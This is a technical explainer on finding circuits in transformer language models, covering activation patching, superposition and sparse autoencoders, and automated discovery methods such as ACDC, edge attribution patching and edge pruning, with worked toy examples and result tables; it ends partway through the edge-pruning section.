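# Recovering circuits in transformers: automated discovery and the reading of weights

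## What is a circuit in a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers learned in training rather than rules written by a programmer. A circuit is a small part of the network that carries out one behaviour, such as closing an open parenthesis. Looking for circuits is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that a person can follow.

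The idea began with image models. Chris Olah and colleagues argued in the essay *Zoom In* (2020) that the connections between a network's neurons contain algorithms that researchers can recover. Transformers have parts that those image models lacked. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues developed a way to describe these parts in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and much later research has adopted it.

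### From an open parenthesis to a prediction

Take the prompt "My dog (a beagle". A competent model should give ")" a high probability as the next token, tokens being the words, word fragments and punctuation marks into which the model cuts its text. Suppose the tokens here are "My", "dog", "(", "a" and "beagle". The model looks up a vector for each, its embedding, and that vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M, a small model that researchers often experiment on, and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step for layer $i$ as

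$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e,$$

where $e$ stands for the embeddings, $a^{(i)}$ for the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^{(i)}$ for the output of its MLP.

The prediction comes from the last position, "beagle", whose embedding holds no trace of a parenthesis two tokens back. Attention heads carry information of this sort from one position to another. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, a head adds to position $i$ the vector

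$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed after training, but the attention weights $A_{ij}$ depend on the text. The head computes them by comparing a query vector from position $i$ with a key vector from each position $j$, and they sum to one. A head that puts most of its attention on "(" therefore adds a fixed linear function of that position's vector to the stream at "beagle".

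The MLP acts on each position separately, computing $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. (Many recent models use a variant with an additional multiplication.) Each entry of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$ is the activation of one neuron. A neuron might become active when the stream contains evidence of both an open parenthesis and a finished phrase, and adding its column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the stream might then make ")" a more likely next token.

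After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at "beagle" into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results to get probabilities.

### The transformer as a graph

Nothing in this process overwrites the residual stream. Whatever a component in layer 9 reads is the embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier components added, and because it reads through a matrix, the sum splits into separate terms:

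$$W_{\text{in}}\Big(e + \sum_k o_k\Big) = W_{\text{in}}e + \sum_k W_{\text{in}}o_k ,$$

with $o_k$ the output of earlier component $k$. A head in layer 0 has its own term in this sum, just as a head in layer 8 does. So one can draw the model as a graph in which an edge joins every component to every later one, however many layers lie between them, even though the software only ever keeps a running total. When both ends of an edge are linear, multiplying the matrices along it gives a "virtual weight".

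Before each component reads the stream, the model normalises it by dividing it by a number that depends on the whole vector. The terms still add, but they share a scale that varies with the input. Elhage and colleagues ignore this complication to keep their equations simple.

The researcher chooses how detailed to make the graph. Nodes can be heads and MLP layers, or individual neurons, with or without a separate copy for each token position. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. Their ACDC algorithm searches such graphs automatically.

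A circuit is a subgraph, a set of nodes and edges that together account for a behaviour on a given kind of input. For parentheses, it might consist of the head that attends back to "(", a few MLP layers that use its output, and the edges from them to the logits. The subgraph need not be the smallest that works. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically test only whether the circuit they found is sufficient.

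### Breaking the model on purpose

The simplest way to test whether a component belongs to the circuit is to remove its contribution and see whether the model gets worse at predicting ")". This is called ablation, and it requires choosing what to replace the contribution with.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, but zero has no special meaning to the model. If a head adds roughly the same large vector on every input, later layers have come to depend on it, and removing it can wreck predictions that have nothing to do with parentheses. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset, which keeps the constant part. However, a signal that is $+5$ inside parentheses and $-5$ outside has an average near 0, a value it may never take in real text. Resampled ablation avoids this by using the component's value on another input. Conmy and colleagues prefer it for that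 reason, but on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, they found that ACDC did poorly with resampled values and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

Resampling becomes much more precise when a researcher chooses that other input carefully, a method called activation patching. The researcher pairs the prompt with a corrupted one that differs in one respect, such as "My dog, a beagle", where a comma replaces the parenthesis and the natural next token is another comma. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the clean prompt with one head's output overwritten by the saved value, and measures how the prediction changes. Since both prompts are about a dog and have the same length, any change must come from the parenthesis.

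Here is a made-up case, with a vocabulary of just two tokens so that the arithmetic stays short.

| Run | Logit of ")" | Logit of "," | Difference | Probability of ")" | KL divergence from clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Clean prompt, one head patched | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Corrupted prompt | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.12 | 2.00 |

The last column is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the clean distribution $P$ and the altered one $Q$, summing over all tokens $t$,

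$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to tokens that $P$ favours.

The measured effect of patching the head depends on the metric. In the same experiment, the patch moves the model 50% of the way from the clean run to the corrupted one by logit difference, 29% by probability, and 12% by KL divergence. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the method of corruption can change the conclusion of a patching study. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components add to logits and so a head's share does not depend on what the others have already contributed. However, a patch that only lowers the logit of the wrong answer also increases the logit difference, so it looks like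 an improvement. KL divergence compares the whole output and counts deviations in either direction, which makes it less prone to this error, but it also includes changes unrelated to the task.

The direction of the patch also matters. Putting corrupted values into a clean run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary, while putting clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. The two tests can find different components. Suppose a neuron fires only if it receives a signal from both head A and head B. Noising either head silences the neuron, so noising finds both, but denoising one head restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. Now suppose a signal from either head is enough. Noising A has no effect because B still activates the neuron, but denoising either head makes the neuron fire again, so denoising finds both.

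This kind of redundancy occurs in real models. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe six neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They zeroed all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except four that matter on a large share of all prompts. The prediction stayed nearly intact, with a mean KL divergence of 0.06. Removing any one of the six left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, so testing them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Removing all six raised it to 4.56.

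Patching a component affects everything downstream of it. To test a single edge, a researcher sends the replacement value to only one later component and the original value to all the others. With this variant, called path patching, the researcher can distinguish a head that acts on the logits directly from one that acts through an MLP.

### Neurons, features and superposition

Heads and MLP layers are coarse nodes. We can know that the MLP in layer 5 matters for parentheses and still know little about what it computes. Neurons are finer nodes, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so an edge into one of them has no single interpretation. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

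A leading explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, the model's natural units are features, directions in activation space that each represent one recognisable property of the text. The model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular and they overlap. For example, if three features are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. When only the first is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are $1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12$, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. When the first two are both active with strength 1, each reads only $\tfrac12$. This misreading of features that are active together is called interference, and it makes superposition useful only when features are rarely active at the same time.

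Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, the simplest being features that are perpendicular to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Still, if the hypothesis is right, it suggests a remedy: search for a large set of directions such that each activation vector is a sum of only a few. A sparse autoencoder does this. In the version by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an activation vector $x$ becomes a list of feature strengths $c$, from which the network rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$:

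$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top}c = \sum_i c_i f_i .$$

The rows $f_i$ of the matrix $M$ are the feature directions. There are more of them than $x$ has dimensions: at twice the width, a 512-dimensional residual stream gets 1,024 features. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1 ,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many active features, and $\alpha$ sets the exchange rate between them.

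Cunningham and colleagues graded the features by having a language model describe each one and then predict from the description where it would be active. Their features scored higher than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, but the advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the final layer. Features are also better targets for patching, because one can change the strength of a single $c_i$ without changing the rest of the vector. Removing a feature for apostrophes, for example, lowered the logit of "s" more than that of any other token.

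The autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ never quite equals $x$, so a circuit made of features needs an extra error node for whatever the autoencoder missed, and nobody can interpret that node. The autoencoder also sometimes splits one concept into several features. Arora and colleagues cite these defects in arguing that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons had measured the output of the MLP, after $W_{\text{out}}$ has mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before that mixing, circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B shrank by a factor of about a hundred. With a better scoring method as well, some 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, making the circuit about as compact as one made of autoencoder features.

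Parentheses may be another case where neurons are good units. Shilov and colleagues found a group of 32 neurons for closing them, spread over eight of the first nine layers. After the Python fragment "class Solution(object" the intact model gives "):" a probability of 0.96. Without the 32 neurons, it predicts a bare ":" at 0.92 and leaves the parenthesis open. It's less clear how common such groups are. The groups they found accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, against 3% for a random baseline, but failing to find a group doesn't show that none exists. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had already reported clean examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in real language models. So neurons can be poor units for describing a circuit, but they aren't always.

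### Interventions and weights

Every experiment so far runs the model on chosen prompts, changes something, and watches the output. The alternative is to work out from the weights alone how each part would affect the next. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) takes this weight-based approach with ROTATE, a method that separates the several meanings of a neuron without running the model. It relies on the fact that when a neuron's weights encode a single coherent concept, projecting them onto the vocabulary tends to give extreme scores to a few tokens and small ones to the rest.

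An intervention can show that the model uses a component, which inspecting the weights alone cannot do. Because the whole network runs, including its nonlinear parts, the intervention measures the component's actual effect, but only on the prompts tested. If patching on "My dog (a beagle" and a hundred similar sentences identifies a certain head, the result may not hold for nested parentheses or Python code. Patching also misses components that do the same thing on both of the prompts being compared. For example, a head that detects the end of a noun phrase may be necessary for closing the parenthesis, but patching won't identify it if the other prompt is "My dog, a beagle", where the noun phrase ends in the same place.

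Weights are the same on every input. If a head's matrices turn the embedding of "(" into a push towards predicting ")", they do so in any text, whenever the head attends to a "(". Reading the weights can therefore support claims about text that no one has thought to try, which is useful for studying behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the weights don't show how often the head attends to a "(", or whether later layers cancel the push. Some strong connections in the weights may also have no effect, because the parts they connect are never active together. And simple matrix products can't describe an MLP, where the effect of one input on a neuron's output depends on all its other inputs. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLPs, and noted that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

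Their best-known result used both kinds of evidence. In a two-layer model, they found what they named induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. They saw in the weights that a first-layer head passes each token's identity one position forward, and the second-layer head matches the current token against these shifted copies. If this account is right, the heads should work on any repeated sequence, including nonsense, so Elhage and colleagues fed the model random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still found the right places. They had also left many two-head combinations out of their analysis because each looked negligible in the weights. They had not established from the weights whether these combinations were negligible when added together, so they ablated all of them at once, and the loss barely changed.

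## How can a program find a circuit by removing connections?

Until 2023, researchers found circuits in language models by patching one component at a time and deciding for themselves where to look next. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with a number above 32. For the corrupted prompts, they changed the last two digits of the starting year to 01. They worked backwards from the logits, first patching each component's direct contribution to them, and found that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one attention head mattered. An MLP can't move information about the starting year from an earlier position, so they then patched the inputs of those MLPs and found several heads that attend to the year. When they used corrupted values everywhere outside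 this circuit, the model kept 89.5% of its score.

Much of this work is mechanical, and Conmy and colleagues automated it with a program called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). The program removes connections one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the output too much.

### What the researcher chooses

ACDC automates only the patching. A researcher still has to pick the behaviour, collect prompts that elicit it, and work out afterwards what each part of the circuit does. To study how a model closes parentheses, for example, the researcher could collect a hundred prompts like "My dog (a beagle" and pair each with a corrupted version such as "My dog, a beagle".

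The researcher also chooses the graph. In GPT-2 Small, Conmy and colleagues split each head into its query, key and value inputs, which gives 32,923 edges. An edge into a head's query or key can change where the head attends, while an edge into its value changes what it copies. They usually merged all token positions to save time, but a merged graph can't show that a head does different jobs at different positions, as one layer 1 head does in a small model that completes Python documentation.

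Finally, the researcher needs a metric (KL divergence by default) and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC removes an edge only if doing so raises the metric by less than $\tau$.

### From the output back to the input

Call the full graph $G$ and the part that remains $H$, which starts as a copy of $G$. Edges in $H$ carry values from the clean prompt, and removed edges carry values from the corrupted prompt. ACDC then works like this:

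1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every component's output.
2. Start at the output node. Switch one of the edges entering it to the corrupted value, and run the model on the clean prompts.
3. Compute the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph, $H_{\text{new}}$. Remove the edge for good if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau ,$$

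and restore it otherwise.

4. Do the same for the other edges into this node, then move back to the next node, and continue until no nodes are left.

Working backwards from the output lets ACDC discard whole branches. Once it has removed every edge out of a head, the edges into that head can no longer affect the output, so ACDC removes them too.

The inequality compares each removal with the current graph, so $\tau$ limits the damage from a single removal but not the total. AutoCircuit, an open-source library that includes a later version of ACDC, updates the baseline after every removal. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used this library to study how five Pythia models copy a token from earlier in the text. For the smallest model, Pythia-70M, they set $\tau$ to about 0.0016, and the finished circuit had a divergence of 0.24, roughly 150 times $\tau$.

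No formula gives the right threshold $\tau$. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values for each model and weighed the size of each circuit against its divergence. Raising or lowering $\tau$ by a factor of 2.5 changed the number of edges by a factor of two to three.

### Two heads that do the same job

ACDC never goes back to an edge it has removed, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. Here is a hypothetical case. A one-layer model has two heads, A and B, and an MLP. On "My dog (a beagle", each head sends the MLP a signal of 1, meaning that a parenthesis is open. On "My dog, a beagle", each sends 0. The MLP combines the two signals $a$ and $b$ into

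$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b),$$

which is 1 if either head sends a 1 and 0 if neither does. Suppose that the prediction depends on nothing else. The model gives ")" a probability of 0.98 when the MLP's result is 1 and 0.12 when it is 0, which makes the KL divergence 2.00, as in the made-up table earlier. With $\tau = 0.05$, ACDC proceeds as follows.

| Step | Edge tested | Rise in KL divergence | Result |
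|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP → output | 2.00 | kept |
| 2 | B → output | 0 | removed |
| 3 | A → output | 0 | removed |
| 4 | embeddings → output | 0 | removed |
| 5 | B → MLP | 0 | removed |
| 6 | A → MLP | 2.00 | kept |
| 7 | embeddings → MLP | 0 | removed |
| 8 | embeddings → B | 0 | removed |
| 9 | embeddings → A | 2.00 | kept |

The three remaining edges form a path through head A. At step 5, A was still supplying the signal, so cutting off B made no difference. By step 6, A was the only source left, so ACDC had to keep it. If ACDC had tested A before B, it would have removed A and kept B.

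Either circuit reproduces the prediction perfectly, but each is misleading about the full model. A researcher who ablates head A in the full model, expecting the parenthesis to stay open, will see no change because B still sends its signal. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer around the same formula, and ACDC kept only one of the two heads.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement an OR gate. They show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains only one edge from each OR gate, so even a perfect search for small, faithful circuits would omit the backups. To avoid this, they combine noising, which ACDC uses, with denoising, since each finds inputs that the other can miss.

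Something similar seems to happen in real models. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times on each kind of prompt, with fresh samples each time, and got different circuits that did the same job.

### Comparison with circuits found by hand

To test whether ACDC picks the right edges, Conmy and colleagues used five behaviours whose circuits were already known. They also included a sixth task, induction, which had no reference circuit.

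| Task | Model | Example | Task metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | GPT-2 Small | A sentence about John and Mary that ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" → "John" | Logit difference |
| Docstring | 4-layer model without MLPs | Next variable name in a Python function's documentation | Logit difference |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 Small | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" → "18" or higher | Probability difference |
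| tracr-xproportion | Compiled transformer | a, x, b, x → 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 | Squared error |
| tracr-reverse | Compiled transformer | 0, 3, 2, 1 → 1, 2, 3, 0 | Squared error |
| Induction | 2-layer model without MLPs | "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" → "ley" | Negative log-probability |

The probability difference is the total probability of valid years minus the total probability of invalid ones. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit for those two tasks is known for certain.

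They compared ACDC with two older pruning methods, which they adapted to look for circuits. Subnetwork Probing (SP) comes from Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, who used gradient descent to learn which weights of a model to keep for a linguistic task. In the adapted version, each component $C$ has a mask value $z$ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

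$$z\,C(x) + (1-z)\,C(x'),$$

a mixture of its values on the clean prompt $x$ and the corrupted prompt $x'$. Training adjusts all the mask values together to reduce the KL divergence, with a penalty for every component it keeps. At the end, each mask value rounds to 0 or 1.

Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) originates in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), by Michel, Levy and Neubig. It gives each component a score and keeps the $k$ highest. In the adapted version, with $F$ as the metric and $n$ pairs of prompts, the score is

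$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\big(C(x_i) - C(x_i')\big)^{\top}\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right| .$$

The gradient is how fast the metric changes with the component's output. Multiplying it by the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs estimates the effect of patching without doing the patch. This is quick, but the estimate can be badly wrong. In the OR gate, the ReLU is flat when both heads output 1, so both gradients are zero and HISP finds neither head.

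Each method has a setting that makes its circuits larger or smaller. At each value of this setting, Conmy and colleagues computed the share of reference edges that the method found and the share of other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that can separate reference edges from other edges perfectly. They joined the points with steps, which is the most pessimistic way to draw the curve, so an area below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a method is worse than guessing.

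| Task | Metric used in the search | ACDC | SP | HISP | ACDC with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
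| tracr-xproportion | Squared error | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| tracr-reverse | Squared error | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

All columns but the last use corrupted values. With KL divergence, ACDC scores highest on all three language tasks. The comparison is a little unfair to SP and HISP, which choose components rather than edges, but ACDC also leads on these tasks when the scores count components. Its advantage is small when averaged over all five tasks, with KL divergence used for the language ones. ACDC scores 0.72, compared with 0.71 for HISP and 0.66 for SP.

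In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) call ACDC's results relatively poor. They think its main contribution was the idea that programs can find circuits and researchers can grade those programs against known answers. Their assessment seems fair, given how close the averages are.

In the best-known result, a run on the Greater-Than task kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of them in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. The run also recovered all five types of component in that circuit. AutoCircuit's *Greaterthan official*, a code version of the circuit, groups them as two sets of heads in layer 0, early MLPs, heads in the middle layers, and late MLPs.

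The run found only about a quarter of the reference circuit, which has 262 edges in the version that Conmy and colleagues used for scoring. It also used the probability difference, with which ACDC scored only 0.46 across all thresholds. One threshold can therefore give a clean circuit even when ACDC does badly overall, but someone studying a new behaviour has no reference circuit for identifying that threshold.

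Agreement with a reference circuit can also be misleading. On the Docstring task, one ACDC run kept 34 edges and closely matched the 37-edge reference. The full model favours the right answer by an average logit difference of 0.48. The reference circuit scores −1.6 and ACDC's circuit −1.7, so both favour a wrong answer on average. The researchers who proposed the reference edges had no software for testing them individually. With a lower threshold, ACDC kept 258 edges and the logit difference rose to 0.58.

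### Circuits that do not exist

For induction, Conmy and colleagues compared methods without a reference circuit by measuring how well circuits of different sizes reproduced the full model's predictions. With zero ablation, ACDC did slightly better for circuits with more than 20 of the model's 305 edges.

They also tested whether the methods would find a circuit where there was none. They took a trained network and shuffled the weights within the heads' query, key and value matrices, and the MLPs' biases. This "reset" network can't perform the original behaviour, although its activations keep roughly their usual size. If a method still finds a subgraph of it that imitates the trained model, the behaviour must come from the choice of what to ablate.

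All three methods did much worse on the reset network than on the trained one, as they should. SP and HISP still made some progress on it with zero ablation, and SP also made some, though less, with corrupted values. ACDC seems less prone to finding circuits that don't exist, an advantage the ROC scores don't measure.

### Negative heads, metrics and corrupted inputs

Some heads in GPT-2 Small make the right answer, "John" in the IOI example, less likely. When ACDC is set to maximise the logit difference, removing one of these "negative" heads counts as an improvement, so ACDC always removes it. Conmy and colleagues never recovered the negative heads with this metric.

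Removing negative heads does produce a KL divergence, but often a small one. Suppose that a model's only options are ")" and ",", and that it favours ")" by a logit difference of 4. Removing a head that had been adding 1 to this difference lowers it to 3, for a KL divergence of 0.012. Removing a negative head that had been subtracting 1 raises it to 5, for a divergence of only 0.007, because the model already gave ")" nearly all the probability. A threshold of 0.01 would keep the helpful head and drop the negative one, even though each changes the logit difference by the same amount.

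On IOI, a run with a threshold of 0.0575 recovered nine heads. All nine were among the 26 in the reference circuit, but none were negative heads. A run with a threshold of about 0.004 did recover negative heads. It kept 443 edges, including many to heads that the manual study hadn't reported. These heads could be false positives, or the manual study could have missed them.

The choice of metric matters for more than negative heads. Switching from KL divergence to the task's own metric lowers ACDC's score from 0.87 to 0.59 on IOI and from 0.85 to 0.46 on Greater-Than, while HISP's score barely changes. A circuit can have a larger logit difference than the full model, so a search that favors larger differences may return a circuit that performs the task more strongly than the model does. In one early IOI run, the logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0 as ACDC removed edges.

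The corrupted inputs caused the most serious failure. On the two tracr models, Conmy and colleagues paired each list with a different list from the same dataset, and ACDC scored 0.68 and 0.20, compared with 1.00 when it used zeros. They identified one reason that ACDC can miss an edge with corrupted inputs. Some components in these models use only the positions of the items, which are the same in both lists, so patching them changes nothing and ACDC removes the edge. They randomised the position information in the corrupted runs to prevent this, but the scores were still low. Zeros may suit compiled models because each variable has its own directions in the residual stream, where zero can mean that the variable is absent.

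This doesn't make zero ablation the better default, because it lowered ACDC's score on all three language tasks. The largest drop was on IOI, from 0.87 to 0.54. With corrupted values, however, ACDC did worst on the two tracr tasks, which are the only ones for which the correct circuit is certain.

### The cost of testing every edge

ACDC needs a separate forward pass over the prompts for every edge, so GPT-2 Small takes 32,923 passes at one threshold. AutoCircuit tries 20 thresholds by default, or about 660,000 passes in total, but it saves time by skipping the layers before the edge being tested. Conmy and colleagues finished their nine-head IOI run in 8 minutes on one A100 GPU by not splitting the heads. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

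The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components and depends much less on the number of weights. Pythia-410M, with 24 layers of 16 heads each, has 80,581 edges in the graph that Bayat Makou and colleagues used. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many weights but only 10,009 edges, because it has 16 layers of 8 heads each. Finding the team's 75 circuits, including the search for thresholds, took about 736 GPU-hours, which limited how often they could repeat a run.

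In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge much faster, and suggest running ACDC afterwards on the edges that remain. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a later gradient method on their copying task, with circuits the same size as ACDC's. In the models larger than Pythia-160M, its circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%.

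## Can gradients or learned masks find circuits faster?

ACDC reruns the model for every edge it tests, so most attempts to speed up circuit discovery evaluate many edges at once. One approach estimates the effect of every edge from a gradient. Another gives each edge an adjustable mask and uses gradient descent to learn which edges to prune.

### Scoring every edge with one gradient

Take an edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$. It carries the vector $z_u$ on the clean prompt and $z_u'$ on the corrupted one. Let $M$ be the metric, such as the logit of ")" minus the logit of ",", and let $x_v$ be the input to $v$. Patching the edge changes $x_v$ by $z_u' - z_u$. If this change is small, the effect on $M$ is roughly the change multiplied by the slope of $M$:

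$$M(\text{edge patched}) - M(\text{clean}) \approx (z_u' - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v} .$$

Syed and colleagues use the right-hand side as the edge's score. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), applies the HISP formula from the last section to edges instead of whole components.

The method takes little compute because $x_v$ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. Adding a small vector to any one term changes the sum by the same vector, so all edges into $v$ share a single gradient. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives all the $z_u$, a forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives all the $z_u'$, and one ordinary backward pass gives the gradient for every $v$. Computing the edge scores then takes only multiplication. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of prompts and keep the $k$ edges with the largest absolute values.

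They compared EAP with ACDC on the IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than tasks. EAP had the larger area under the ROC curve on two of the three, and ACDC with KL divergence had the larger area on the other. However, EAP's scores were poor estimates of the effects of patching. On Docstring, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and overstated the effects by a factor of about two. Some of the worst errors involved edges from the embeddings, where the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the edge moved towards its corrupted value. EAP can still pick good edges if the important ones get large scores, even if those scores are inaccurate. On IOI, only six edges outside the reference circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

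### When the gradient is flat

Suppose the metric depends on a single number $x$ through $M(x) = \min(x, 1)$, with $x = 2$ on the clean prompt and $x = 0$ on the corrupted one. The true effect of patching is

$$M(0) - M(2) = 0 - 1 = -1 .$$

At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so its slope is 0 and EAP's estimate is

$$(0 - 2)\times M'(2) = -2 \times 0 = 0 .$$

EAP would discard an edge that matters as much as any edge can. This is also why HISP missed both redundant heads in the last section, since $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ equals $\min(a + b, 1)$.

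KL divergence causes the same problem for every edge. The divergence between the full model's prediction and itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero. EAP therefore can't use the metric that worked best for ACDC on language tasks.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this with an older technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, replaces the slope at the clean value with the average slope along the straight path from the corrupted value to the clean one. In the example, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is ½ and the estimate becomes

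$$(0 - 2)\times \tfrac12 = -1 ,$$

which is correct. With only one variable, it always will be, since the average slope times the distance is the total change. A computer has to approximate the average with a few points. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, two of the slopes are 1 and three are 0, which gives −0.8.

In a transformer, EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two prompts. If $e$ and $e'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, the score is

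$$(z_u' - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)}{\partial x_v} .$$

For the parenthesis prompts, this means running the model on inputs whose third token lies partway between "," and "(". Hanna and colleagues used $m = 5$, so the method needs about five times as many gradients as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, because the model's predictions on the blended prompts differ from its prediction on the clean prompt.

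Blending the whole input changes what the score measures. In the example with two redundant heads, patching one head alone has no effect. But if both signals rise together from 0 to 1 along the path, the average slope is ½ for each head, so each gets a score of $-1 \times \tfrac12 = -\tfrac12$. The two scores add up to −1, the effect of patching both heads together. EAP-IG would therefore keep both heads, while ACDC keeps one and EAP scores both as zero.

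Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance on clean prompts and 0 is its performance on corrupted ones. They also built circuits from real patching scores, testing each edge separately.

EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP on four tasks. The gap in faithfulness was about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than, and at least 0.2 at every size when the model had to name a capital's country. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits had zero faithfulness below 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, and many of their heads had no incoming edges, so a clean-up step deleted those heads. When the model had to name a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while EAP reached only half.

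EAP-IG had no such advantage on IOI. With the logit difference, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8. Averaging gradients fixes the problem of flat slopes but doesn't make EAP-IG a reliable substitute for patching.

### Training a mask over the edges

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search as an optimisation problem. They freeze the model's weights and give every edge from $j$ to $i$ a mask value $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. Component $i$ then computes

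$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j} z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\Big),$$

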